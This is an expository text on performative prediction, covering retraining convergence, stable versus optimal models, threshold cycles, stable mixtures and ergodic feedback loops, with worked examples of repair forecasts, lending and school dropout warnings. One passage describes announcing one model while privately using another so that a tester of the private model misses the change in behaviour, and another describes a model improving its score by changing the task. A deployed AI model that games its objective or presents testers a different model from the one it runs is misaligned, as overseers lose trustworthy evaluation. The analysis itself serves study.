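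Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if ρ is 1 or more, or if the loss lacks smoothness or strong convexity. A particular system may still settle when ρ is above 1, because the requirement that ρ be below 1 is meant to guarantee convergence even in the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using 18,357 records from a public credit dataset and a formula for how applicants change three of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Full retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. They also tried taking a single training step per round, which requires less computation. This converged for small values of ε too, although none of the values they tried met the theorem's condition for that method.

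The theorem also assumes that developers can see the whole distribution D(θ), but in practice they have only a sample. Perdomo and colleagues prove that models retrained on samples reach a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stay there if ρ is below 0.5. The sample size their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of variables per data point. With the simulated bank's ten features and one outcome, halving the size of the neighbourhood would multiply the required sample by about 2,000.

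### A failure rate at the stable model

At a stable model, D(θ) is a fixed operational profile. The company can test its 2-hour forecast on recent jobs, which come from the same distribution as the next ones, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is well defined, at 4.6%. The standard arithmetic for failure-free demands then applies if the demands are also independent, which they would not be if one long job delayed the next.

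Under the distribution map, any model has a fixed profile as long as nobody replaces it. If the company stopped retraining at the 1-hour forecast, it would have a well-defined PFD of 50%. With a stable model, the failure rate on the fitting data is also the rate in use, and routine retraining does not change the model. Until retraining reaches a stable model, each release needs its own measurement in use, because the earlier data describe a profile that the release will change.

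*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a simple check for stability. Developers collect data under current conditions, fit a new model and see whether the one in use does at least as well. The smaller the difference that matters, the more data this takes. With the 1.875-hour forecast in use, jobs average 1.9375 hours, and the company would need about 64 jobs for that gap to reach two standard errors. A gap a quarter of that size would take about 1,000 jobs. To account for sampling uncertainty, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops methods of statistical inference for the stable model under repeated retraining.

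Passing this check doesn't show that a model is good. Under the 2-hour forecast, jobs take twice as long as they would under a forecast of 0, and the company's error records don't show this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears their own ideas confirmed without learning whether they would hold up elsewhere.

### Stable models with high losses

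For the repair company, the stable model and the optimal model both forecast 2 hours, because that is the only forecast with an average error of zero. In general the two models differ. Perdomo and colleagues give an example about predicting a biased coin, which *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) retells as a bank predicting loan repayments. The bank has two equally large groups of applicants and forecasts a repayment probability of ½ + θ for one group and ½ − θ for the other. The true probabilities are ½ + μ + εθ and ½ − μ − εθ, where μ is each group's difference from ½ without the forecast's effect and ε is the strength of that effect. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

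If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable bank forecasts that 75% of the first group and 25% of the second will repay, and both forecasts are exactly right. If it treats everyone in the first group as a repayer and everyone in the second as a defaulter, it is wrong about 25% of applicants. The optimal bank forecasts 83% and 17%, while the true rates are about 77% and 23%. Its exaggerated forecasts push the two groups further apart and make their behaviour easier to predict, so it is wrong about 23% of applicants. Like the program in Krueger and colleagues' loop, the bank has improved its score by changing the task, and here more people in the second group default as a result. Retraining would undo the exaggeration and return the bank to the stable model.

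Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues show that the institution can do even better by announcing one model and privately using another. Suppose the bank announces forecasts of 100% and 0%, and applicants respond as before. The true rates become 80% and 20%. The bank privately uses these rates and is wrong about only 20% of applicants. Because the profile depends on the announced model and the failures depend on the private one, a tester who examined only the private model would miss a change of profile caused by a new announcement.

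A stable model can also be the worst one possible, even when ρ is below 1. Miller and colleagues prove this with a constructed example, which can be read as a shop choosing an advertising level θ between 0 and 10. Advertising costs θ²/2 and earns z per unit, where z rises with the level as 0.75θ. The shop's true profit is therefore 0.25θ², which peaks at 25 when θ is 10. But the shop's model treats z as fixed and picks the most profitable level for that z, which is θ = z. Starting at level 10, the shop observes z = 7.5 and cuts the level to 7.5, expecting a profit of about 28. The smaller campaign earns less per unit, so the actual profit is about 14. The next cut lowers the profit to about 8. Repeated retraining moves the level towards 0, where the model is stable and the profit is 0, the lowest possible.

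Here ρ is 0.75, so the theorem guarantees that retraining converges, but it converges to no advertising and no profit, the worst result in the range. Each refit looks like an improvement on the current data but makes the outcome worse once released. In this construction, the same thing happens whenever ρ is between 0.5 and 1.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the largest change in loss per unit change in the data. But Miller and colleagues point out that L is often too large for this limit to be useful. If the repair company's jobs and forecasts could both range from 0 to 4 hours, L would be 8 and the limit would be 2 × 8 × 0.5 / 2 = 4 hours. No two forecasts in that range can differ by more than 4 hours, so the limit excludes nothing, even though the two models coincide. To find an optimal model, developers have to learn how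 the population reacts. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map first and then searching for the model that performs best on it.

### What the map leaves out

The framework assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of when developers release it or what came before. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it also doesn't specify how long the population takes to react. Traffic might settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, but loan applicants might take years to learn how a new scoring model works. If developers collect data too early, they fit the next model to a population that is still changing, and a failure rate from that period describes neither the old profile nor the new one. Waiting for the population to settle could make retraining impractically slow, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution. When the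 distribution also depends on earlier models, a different kind of map is needed, which a later section covers.

Developers also rarely know ε. The repair company could estimate it from its first few rounds. The forecast rises by 1 hour and then by 0.5, so if each rise is half the one before, it will rise by another 0.5 in total and settle at 2 hours. But ε is a bound over all pairs of models, and a few releases show only how people react to those few. If technicians reacted more strongly to forecasts above 1.9 hours, the early rounds would not show it. Kehrenberg and colleagues are not aware of anyone who has recorded a real distribution map by releasing a series of models and measuring the response. Experiments in this field generally assume a formula for the reaction, sometimes adding it to real data.

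Uncertainty about ε matters most if the company wants to skip the rounds and compute the stable forecast in advance. If it estimated ε at 0.5, it would forecast 2 hours. If the true value were 0.6, jobs would take 2.2 hours and 11.8% of forecasts would fail, instead of 4.6%. The failure rate would also be 11.8% if the true value were 0.4. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) contains a similar general result. If developers know the parameters of the reaction only to within an interval, some error proportional to the interval's width remains, however much pre-release data they collect.

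A finite ε may not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes how schools in Wisconsin offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than students just above it, so a tiny change in a student's prediction can have a large effect on the outcome. Farina and Perdomo conclude that the distribution map is discontinuous, which seems too strong as a general claim. If thousands of students have predictions spread evenly around the cutoff, a slightly different model moves only a few of them across it, and the population as a whole changes gradually. The map does jump when many people share the same prediction, as the patients in the hospital example did.

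### Weaker conditions

Perdomo and colleagues measured the distance between models by their parameters, which suits neural networks badly because two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) loosened the theorem's conditions by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead. Their loss has to be convex in the predictions, as squared error is, but not in the network's parameters.

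*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) defines sensitivity, ε, in a way that developers can measure. It is the difference between a model's prediction errors on the data that two releases produce, divided by the distance between the releases. For the paper's classifiers, which can be nonlinear, retraining converges if εC is below 1. Developers choose C, which weighs prediction errors against a penalty on large parameters, so they can make it small.

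However, a heavier penalty can make retraining settle without making the forecasts reliable. Suppose the repair company has ε = 1, where retraining never settled, and adds a penalty of θ²/2 to its loss. This raises γ from 2 to 3 and lowers ρ to two thirds, so retraining now settles at a forecast of 2 hours, but only because the penalty makes the model respond less to its errors. Jobs then take 3 hours on average, and 97.7% of forecasts still fail.

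Another obstacle is the number of releases that retraining needs. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method repeatedly cuts the set of candidate models in half. For the repair company at ε = 0.9, the same idea would mean first releasing a forecast in the middle of the possible range, say 15 hours out of 30. Jobs then average 14.5 hours, so the stable forecast must be lower, and the next release is 7.5 hours. The eighth release would come as close to the right forecast of 10 hours as 40 rounds of ordinary retraining. The drawback is that half of the forecasts would fail during the 15-hour trial. The method doesn't need more releases as ρ approaches 1, and it still yields a single, approximately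 stable model when ρ is exactly 1.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds changes that the model did not cause. A share α of the data comes from an outside source that may drift, and the rest reacts to the model. Each round of retraining now multiplies the distance to the stable model by (1 − α)ρ, so outside data help retraining converge, but the stable model moves whenever the outside source does. Suppose a fifth of the company's jobs go to subcontractors who never see the forecast. With ε = 0.5 again, each round closes 60% of the gap to the stable forecast. If the subcontractors' jobs grow longer by 0.3 hours a month, the stable forecast rises by 0.1 hours a month, and a company that retrains monthly will always be about ten minutes behind it.

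Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from lagging behind is at most proportional to the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance that model moves. Retraining on recent data therefore works well under slow drift and badly under rapid, unpredictable change. Even when it works, the profile keeps changing, so a PFD measured in March may be out of date by June.

For systems that learn a course of action instead of a prediction, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the limit on how sharply the environment reacts with a weaker limit on how far it can move in total. Its results concern mixtures of policies. Farina and Perdomo also use mixtures to handle values of ρ well above 1, where a single stable model may be impractical to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan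 and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a single stable model for such values is, in general, as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient method.

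## When no single stable model exists

Retraining can go on forever if no stable model exists. *Performative Prediction* gives an abstract example, which a school with a cut-off can illustrate.

Suppose a model predicts that each student in a group with identical records has a chance θ of graduating. The school offers them all extra help if θ is at most 1/2. All of them graduate with the help, and none do without it. The outcome is therefore 1 (graduation) if θ is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

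If the first model forecasts 0, the school helps everyone and everyone graduates. Retraining on those records gives a forecast of 1, so the school helps nobody and nobody graduates. The next model forecasts 0 again, and the cycle repeats without end. Each retrained model has a failure rate of 0% when tested on its training data and 100% in service, and more retraining doesn't narrow the gap.

No other forecast is stable either, for the same reason that no single forecast was correct for the hospital's patients when doctors treated only those above a cut-off. The performatively optimal forecast is 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4, but the next retraining would replace it with 1.

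### Cut-offs in real institutions

A smaller effect can also produce the cycle. Suppose 45% of a group graduate without help and 55% with it, and the cut-off is still 50%. A forecast of 45% brings help, so 55% graduate. Retraining then raises the forecast to 55%, so the group gets no help and 45% graduate. The next retraining returns the forecast to 45%. Each forecast is off by ten percentage points.

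If 60% of a group graduated without help and 70% with it, a forecast of 60% would be stable, because the school would withhold help and 60% would graduate. If the rates were 20% and 30%, a forecast of 30% would be stable. Retraining makes the forecast cycle exactly when the group's graduation rate is at or below the cut-off without help and above it with help.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, for example, turned scores into categories. It estimated how likely middle-school students were to graduate on time. Twice a year, schools received a list that marked each student green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). Two students with almost the same score could therefore get different colours. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin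 Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. Farina and Perdomo cite it for the jump in graduation rates described earlier.

That evidence fits the threshold example only loosely. The system ran from 2012 to 2023, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state never gave schools guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. A jump at the cut-off would therefore show that the label changed something, but not what. The evaluation also supports the view among education researchers that social and economic structures largely determine who drops out. If they do, a label probably changes graduation rates much less than in the example, and the cycles would be correspondingly smaller.

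### Stable models that exist but are hard to find

When the population reacts gradually, a stable model exists. Suppose the share of students the school helps falls steadily from everyone at a forecast of 40% to nobody at 60%. At a forecast of 50%, half the students get help and half graduate, so the forecast is stable. But retraining moves away from this forecast, because ρ, the ratio that had to be below 1 for retraining to converge, is now 5. A school that starts with a forecast of 51% gets 45% on the next round, then 75%, then 0%, then 100%, and then alternates between 0% and 100% as before.

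With a single forecast, this is easy to repair by halving the range of candidates, as in the repair company's case. It is harder for models with many parameters. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (January 2026), Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player in a game gains by switching alone. "Complete" means that an efficient method for this problem would give an efficient method for every problem in the class.

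The proof hides a hard problem inside a population's reaction. Take any continuous function T that maps a set of models to itself, and suppose that finding a fixed point of T, a model x with T(x) = x, is hard. Now let the population react to model x by producing data with the average

(1 − λ)x + λT(x)

where λ is a small positive number. With a squared-error loss, retraining returns exactly this average. The retrained model equals x only if T(x) = x, so the stable models are the fixed points of T. When λ is small, the population mostly returns the model's own forecasts, which keeps ρ close to 1. In exchange, the search has to be more precise, because retraining moves the model by only λ times the distance between x and T(x).

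How far ρ can rise above 1 before a stable model becomes hard to compute depends on the precision developers want. For squared error and parameters between 0 and 1, hard cases exist at ρ = 1.1 if developers require a model that no refit appears to improve by more than about 0.0015. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for values of ρ slightly above 1, but the amount by which ρ can exceed 1 shrinks with the fourth power of the precision.

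PPAD-hardness rules out an efficient method only if the class has none, which is widely believed but unproved. A second result in the paper holds without this assumption. In the worst case, any method that learns about the population only by submitting a model and seeing what retraining returns needs a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Both results describe the worst case for finding a stable model that does exist. Finding one may be easier with real populations. When loan applicants change their features to get a better score, it is an open question how hard a stable model is to find, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it may be easier.

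### Several learners at once

Many systems share a population with other systems that also retrain. Drivers use several navigation apps, and a lender's applicants have scores from other lenders. Narang and colleagues (2023), whose result Farina and Perdomo summarise, proved that retraining converges in this setting if the square root of the sum of the learners' squared ρ values is below 1. Three learners with a ρ of 0.5 each meet this condition because the root is 0.87, but four don't because the root is exactly 1.

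Suppose two repair companies use the same technicians, and every job takes one hour plus half the sum of the two companies' forecasts of job time. Either company's forecast would settle if the other's stayed fixed. But if both start from a forecast of 0 and retrain together, both forecasts rise by one hour with each retraining and never settle. Each company's ρ, measured against changes in both forecasts, is 0.71, and the combined figure is exactly 1.

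Several learners can also produce chaos, in which a fixed rule with no randomness magnifies small differences until nobody can predict the path. Piliouras and Yu (2023) study this in *Multi-agent performative prediction: From global stability and optimality to chaos*.

In a made-up example of chaotic forecasts, two restaurant guides predict how full a restaurant will be, and diners act on the average of the two. Diners tend to stay away if the average is low, because the place looks unpopular, or if it is high, because they fear a queue. If the average forecast is a, the share of tables filled is 4a(1 − a), and both guides publish that share as their next forecast. Starting from an average of 30%, the next seven forecasts are 84%, 54%, 99%, 2%, 9%, 32% and 87%. Starting from 31%, the seventh is 3%. If the average had started at 75%, every forecast would have been correct.

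A long-run failure rate can still exist here. For this rule, almost every starting point leads to the same long-run frequencies, and the guides miss by more than ten points in about 83% of rounds. But nobody could use that figure to say whether next week's forecast will be within ten points.

### Randomising over past models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo) allows developers to keep a set of models and pick one at random each time, instead of using a single model. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

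Their method relies on regret, a standard measure for algorithms that update a model as data arrive. After T rounds,

Regret = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ)

Regret is the total loss of the models that the algorithm chose, each on its own round's data, minus the total loss on the same data of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks to zero for any sequence of data, even if an opponent picks each data point after seeing the model. The guarantee therefore also holds for a population that reacts to the model.

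Farina and Perdomo prove that a uniform mixture over the T models of any no-regret algorithm is stable to within Regret/T, whatever the distribution map. The proof compares the algorithm with an arbitrary rival model θ′:

1. In round t, the algorithm's model θ_t has some expected excess loss over θ′ on D(θ_t), and some observed excess loss on the data point z_t that actually arrives.
2. The algorithm fixes θ_t before z_t arrives, and z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t). Given everything that has happened so far, the difference between the expected and observed excess therefore averages zero.
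3. A series of such differences is a martingale difference sequence. It behaves like the winnings from a series of fair bets, whose expected total is zero even if the gambler chooses each bet in light of earlier results.
4. The total expected excess is therefore equal, on average, to the total observed excess, which is at most the regret. Dividing by T gives the theorem.

The argument doesn't rely on comparing D(θ) for two nearby models, so the distribution map can be discontinuous at any point. Another version of the theorem covers data that depend on every earlier model.

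Retraining on the latest data alone is not a no-regret algorithm. In the threshold example its squared error is 1 in every round, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have had an error of 1/4 on the same data, so regret grows by 3/4 a round. Retraining on all past data does qualify when the loss is strongly convex, as squared error is here. Each forecast is then the average of all earlier outcomes:

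| Release | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 0 | 0.36 |

From the third release on, the forecast for release t is exactly 1/2 when t is odd and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) when t is even. The formula printed in the paper puts every forecast at or below 1/2, which contradicts the paper's definition and its theorem. If no forecast exceeded 1/2, every student would graduate, and a forecast of 1 would beat the mixture on the mixture's own data.

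Total regret is 1.8 after 6 releases and 2.5 after 100, or 0.025 per release over the 100. The average squared error over those 100 releases is 0.275, and it falls towards 1/4 as the releases continue.

The theorem extends to several learners. If each runs a no-regret algorithm, the record of their joint choices is a stable mixture, meaning that none of them would have done better by switching alone to a fixed model. Because the mixture is over joint choices, the learners can reproduce it only if they all draw their models from the same past round. Rival navigation apps, for example, are unlikely to coordinate in this way.

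### Getting there in fewer releases

The no-regret method can need many releases. In the threshold example, it takes about 280 to make the mixture stable to within 0.01. In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo showed how to build a stable mixture with far fewer, using the halving method described earlier. For a model with d parameters and a tolerance τ, the number of releases grows roughly as d · log(1/τ). They also proved that no method can do much better when τ is small.

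After each release, the developers use the average slope of the loss on the new data to decide which part of the range to discard. When the remaining range is small enough, they calculate the weights of the mixture from the stored slopes, without releasing another model. In the threshold example, the first release is 1/2 and everyone graduates, so the developers search higher. They then release 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, 17/32 and 33/64, and nobody graduates under any of these. After these six releases, an equal mixture of 1/2 and 33/64 is stable to within 0.01.

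If ρ is at most 1, developers can replace a mixture from this method with its average, which is a single stable model. That doesn't work here because the average of 1/2 and 33/64 is just above 1/2. Nobody would graduate under that forecast, and the best fit to the resulting records is a forecast of 0.

The result has two other limits. First, exact stability may be impossible. In the threshold example, mixtures can come arbitrarily close to stability but never reach it. Second, the loss must be convex. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex case in which the loss is lowest when the forecast is far from the outcome, but the outcome always becomes whatever was forecast. Every mixture then misses stability by at least 1/4. A neural network's loss is usually non-convex in its parameters, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to neural networks.

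### Failure rates under a stable mixture

Like a single model, a mixture of models has a fixed operational profile once developers stop updating it. If the school draws a model at random for each student, and students respond to their own forecasts, as Farina and Perdomo assume, then every student faces the same distribution of forecasts and outcomes. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore well defined, and a tester can measure it.

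The failure rate is also very high in the threshold example. The outcome is 1 when the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 when it is higher, so every forecast is off by at least 1/2. If the school counts an error of more than 0.4 as a failure, every forecast in every mixture fails. The average squared error of 1/4 sounds tolerable only because squaring turns an error of 1/2 into a smaller number.

The mixture is also worse for the students than the optimal model. After many releases, about half of its forecasts are exactly 1/2 and half are slightly higher, so the school in effect helps a random half of the students and the others drop out. If every student received a forecast of 1/2, all of them would graduate, and the average loss would be practically the same. But retraining would replace that forecast, because a forecast of 1 fits better when every student graduates.

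How the school draws its models also affects how many independent test results it gets. If it draws one model per term and applies it to 1,000 students, either all of them graduate that term or none do, so ten terms provide ten independent results, not 10,000. Drawing a separate model for each student avoids this, but that isn't possible when people react to the system as a whole, as drivers do to traffic.

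As with a single stable model, the comparison with rival models uses only data that the mixture itself produced. This can matter a lot. For example, if the repair company with ε = 1, whose jobs take an average of an hour longer than forecast, caps its forecasts at 30 hours, its only stable forecast is 30 hours. Jobs then average 31 hours, and 97.7% of forecasts miss by more than half an hour.

Retraining on all past jobs produces a mixture that is no better. The forecasts are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.83 and so on, rising to 5.2 hours at the hundredth release, and each is an hour too short on average. The mixture of all 100 is stable to within about 0.05, compared with an average squared error of about 1.06, yet it fails on 97.7% of jobs. A constant forecast of 5.8 hours would have failed on only about half of those jobs. But if the company released that forecast, jobs would take 6.8 hours on average,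 and it would also fail on 97.7% of them.

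## Environments that remember past actions

A stable model or mixture has a fixed operational profile only if people react to the current models and not to earlier ones. But a backlog of repair jobs from March still affects the jobs in April, even if the company has switched to a different forecast. When past effects persist, the profile can keep changing after developers stop changing the system, so the failure rate in the first week may differ from the rate a year later. Markov chain theory gives conditions under which such a system has a single long-run failure rate.

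### Markov chains and stationary distributions

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. The loop described earlier, in which outputs change the environment's state, fits this definition if the state includes everything that the environment and the system carry forward, such as queues, stored notes and people's habits.

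Suppose a program schedules jobs on a company's servers, which are either calm or strained. At each step, the program has a 0.0001 chance of failing when the servers are calm and a 0.01 chance when they are strained, and it keeps running after a failure. Strained servers have a 0.01 chance of recovering at each step. Calm servers have a 0.001 chance per step of becoming strained because of the program's own choices.

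If p is the probability that the servers are strained now, the probability at the next step is

0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)

Starting from calm, the probability p that the servers are strained rises from 0 to 0.001, then to 0.00199, and then more and more slowly. It levels off when the flow into strain equals the flow out of it, so that 0.001(1 − p) = 0.01p and p is 1/11. The servers are then calm with probability 10/11 and strained with probability 1/11, and these probabilities form a stationary distribution, meaning one that stays the same from step to step.

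A chain is ergodic if its long-run averages are the same whatever the starting state. The ergodic theorem guarantees this when the chain has one stationary distribution π that every start leads to. With probability 1, the share of steps on which the system fails then approaches

Σ π(s) · F(s)

where F(s) is the chance of failure in state s. For the scheduler, this is 10/11 × 0.0001 + 1/11 × 0.01 = 0.001, or ten times the rate that a tester would measure on calm servers.

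### A rate for the system and its surroundings together

If the scheduler caused strain with a chance of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the servers would be strained half the time and the long-run failure rate would be 0.00505. The chance of failure in each state would stay the same, so testing on calm servers and on strained servers would give the same results for the two schedulers.

An upgrade can therefore pass every test and still make service worse. Suppose a new version fails half as often as the old one in each state but has a 0.01 chance of causing strain. Its long-run failure rate is 0.0025, two and a half times the old version's.

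Reliability engineers have long modelled software whose conditions change at random. Soyer's *Reliability of software with an operational profile* describes software that moves between operations, with each fault causing failures at a rate that depends on the current operation. The random process in that model describes how people use the software, so an engineer could estimate it once at a site and apply it to every program under consideration. For the scheduler, the chance of moving from calm to strained depends partly on the program, so the engineer would have to estimate it again for each version.

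Failures also come in clusters. On average, a strained spell lasts 100 steps and produces one failure, but about half of the spells produce none. If the steps were independent, a system with a rate of 0.001 would have a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 steps without a failure. The scheduler, starting from calm, has about an 18% chance. It would take about 5,100 steps to bring that down to 5%. The tester can calculate this number only by knowing how often strain begins and ends.

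### When the starting point decides the rate

Suppose each company's staff decide in the first month whether to trust the scheduler and never change their minds. Staff who trust it leave it alone, and it causes strain with probability 0.001. Staff who don't trust it move jobs around by hand, which raises the probability to 0.01. The combined chain has two sets of states that cannot reach each other, one with a long-run failure rate of 0.001 and the other with a rate of 0.00505. The staff's decision in the first month determines which rate applies to their company.

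Any mixture of the two stationary distributions is also stationary, so the stationary distribution is not unique. If half of the companies trust the scheduler, the average failure rate across companies is about 0.003, but no company has that rate. A million steps at a trusting company would measure its failure rate of 0.001 accurately but provide no evidence about the rate at companies that don't trust the scheduler.

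A chain with finitely many states has a single stationary distribution if every state can eventually reach every other. The chain converges to that distribution from any starting state if, for some number n, every state can reach every state in exactly n steps. Servers that alternated strictly between calm and strained would meet the first condition but not the second. They would have a long-run failure rate, but the chance of failure on the next step would always depend on whether that step was odd or even.

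Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, show how an ordinary controller can make the starting point matter. In their example, ten devices choose at random, at every step, whether to use a shared resource, and a controller broadcasts a signal meant to keep five of them active. Five devices respond to a high signal. Each is active with probability 0.97 when the signal is well above 5 and 0.02 when it is below 5. The other five respond to a low signal, and each is active with probability 0.98 when the signal is below 1 and 0.03 when it is well above 1.

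With a high signal, the first group has 4.85 active devices on average and the second has 0.15. With a low signal, the averages are 0.1 and 4.9. The controller measures only the total, which averages its target of five in both cases, so the signal tends to stay on the side where it started. In 2,000 simulated runs of the loop, a first-group device's average activity after 1,000 steps depended on the controller's initial value. If a device fails whenever it lacks the resource, each first-group device fails on 3% of steps with a high signal and 98% with a low one.

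The controller has integral action, meaning it adds up all past errors and acts on the running total. Engineers use integral action because it removes steady errors, but past errors never drop out of the total. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that if the devices choose from a finite set of options and all the constants are rational numbers, as they are in a digital computer, such a loop cannot have a single long-run distribution that every start leads to. The proof relies on the total moving only in fixed increments, so two controllers whose starting totals differ by a fraction of an increment never reach the same total. This result is weaker than the example suggests, because two such controllers could still produce almost identical failure rates.

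They also simulated a controller whose stored total fades by 1% per step. The starting value then had no long-run effect, but the number of active devices had a small permanent error. More generally, they prove that a loop has a single long-run distribution if two conditions hold. The first is that disturbances fade in the controller, in the filter that processes its measurements, and in the agents. The second is that each possible response by an agent has at least some fixed positive probability, whatever the signal.

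### Lending decisions and a test for ergodicity

Zhou and colleagues apply these ideas to fairness. They define equal impact as every user having the same long-run average outcome, regardless of the starting conditions. They used US census data on income and race to simulate a lender that scored 1,000 households each year from 2002 to 2020 and retrained its scoring model on their repayment records. In the simulation, average default rates for the three racial groups fell towards a similar level.

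Nineteen yearly steps are too few to establish a long-run average, and the lending rule gives another reason for doubt. The lender approves everyone for the first two years and then refuses anyone whose score is below 0.4. The paper's example scorecard adds 5.77 points for an income above $15,000 and subtracts 8.17 times the household's average default rate. A household above that income that defaulted in both of the first two years scores −2.40. It cannot improve its record without a loan, so the lender will keep refusing it unless retraining changes the scorecard. A household with the same income but better luck in those two years keeps its access to credit.

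Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *humancompatible.interconnect*, present a software toolkit for checking such loops before use. Developers describe the AI system, the people who respond to it and the filter on the data, and the toolkit simulates them. It estimates a number C, which bounds how much one step changes the distance between two copies of the loop in different states x and x̂. For every such pair,

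Σ p_m · ‖F_m(x) − F_m(x̂)‖ / ‖x − x̂‖ < C

Here F_m is one of the possible updates of the state and p_m is its probability. If C is below 1, two copies of the loop that receive the same random choices move closer together on average, and the loop is ergodic. Retraining converged for the same kind of reason when ρ was below 1. A controller with integral action fails the test when the devices only switch on or off, because two running totals that differ by 10 still differ by 10 after any update, so the ratio is 1.

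The condition must hold for every pair of states, but a simulation tries only some of them, so an estimate below 1 supports ergodicity but doesn't prove it. Nazarov and colleagues report that estimating C does not scale well to large systems. They also acknowledge that decisions such as "credit approved" or "credit denied" often violate the underlying theory's assumption that people's responses vary smoothly with the signal. Without ergodicity, a long simulation from one starting state may give the wrong long-run rate for another.

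### Retraining when the population remembers

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from the current model and the previous distribution. A Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on the model is a special case.

The repair company can show the difference. Suppose technicians pace themselves partly by the forecast θ and partly by the average job in the previous month, d, so that this month's average is

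1 + εd + εθ

Brown and colleagues use the same formula in an example. They prove that if ε is below 1, keeping one model in use leads to the same distribution from any starting point. For the company with ε = 0.4, a fixed forecast of 5 hours leads to jobs that average 5 hours.

Suppose that jobs averaged 2 hours when the company introduced that forecast. With the same spread and half-hour limit as before, the failure rate changes as follows:

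| Month | Average job (hours) | Forecasts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 4.52 | 47% |
| 3 | 4.81 | 11% |
| 4 | 4.92 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 4.97 | 4.7% |

The forecast stays the same throughout, so until the average settles, a failure rate measured in any one month applies only to that month.

Retraining each month makes convergence harder. The new forecast equals last month's average, so the formula becomes 1 + 2εd, and the averages settle only if ε is below 0.5. In general, Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. Without memory, the condition is that εβ/γ be below 1. At ε = 0.6, the forecast would settle at 2.5 hours if the technicians had no memory. With memory, each month's increase is 1.2 times the previous one, so the forecast never settles.

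Developers could instead wait for the population to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that their version of this method converges, but the rate they guarantee is slower than for retraining every round. They also simulated a credit-scoring model with three groups of loan applicants, two of which reacted one and two rounds late. Retraining every round settled faster in all the settings they tried, but waiting three rounds between retrainings required fewer retrainings when applicants reacted weakly or moderately. These results assume that a fixed transition map exists, and Brown and colleagues admit that there is no clear way to verify this in practice or to measure the map's sensitivity.

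Memory and outside drift can look alike in a record of changing data, but they differ once developers stop changing the model. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, the distribution in each round is a blend of the previous one and the reaction to the current model:

D_t = (1 − δ)D_{t−1} + δD(θ_t)

If δ is 0.1 and the model stays the same, 95% of the data reflect it after 29 rounds, and the rest keeps shrinking. In Lee and Zrnic's framework, earlier models do not affect the data, and a fixed model's failure rate settles only if the outside source of data also settles. They also find a trade-off in which outside changes make the best model harder to follow, while people's reactions to the model make it harder to find.

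### Low regret without a limit

Farina and Perdomo prove a history-dependent version of their theorem, in which the distribution in each round can depend in any way on every model so far and may never settle. Even then, a no-regret algorithm comes within Regret/T of the best fixed model, on average over the random draws. They call the resulting series of models a performatively stable sequence.

A regret guarantee can hold even when no long-run failure rate exists. Suppose a system's tasks are easy for the first 10 steps, impossible until step 100, easy until step 1,000, impossible until step 10,000, and so on. It succeeds on every easy task and fails on every impossible one. Its overall failure rate is 90% after 100 steps, 9% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000, and it keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%. No model could have done better on those tasks, so regret is zero throughout.

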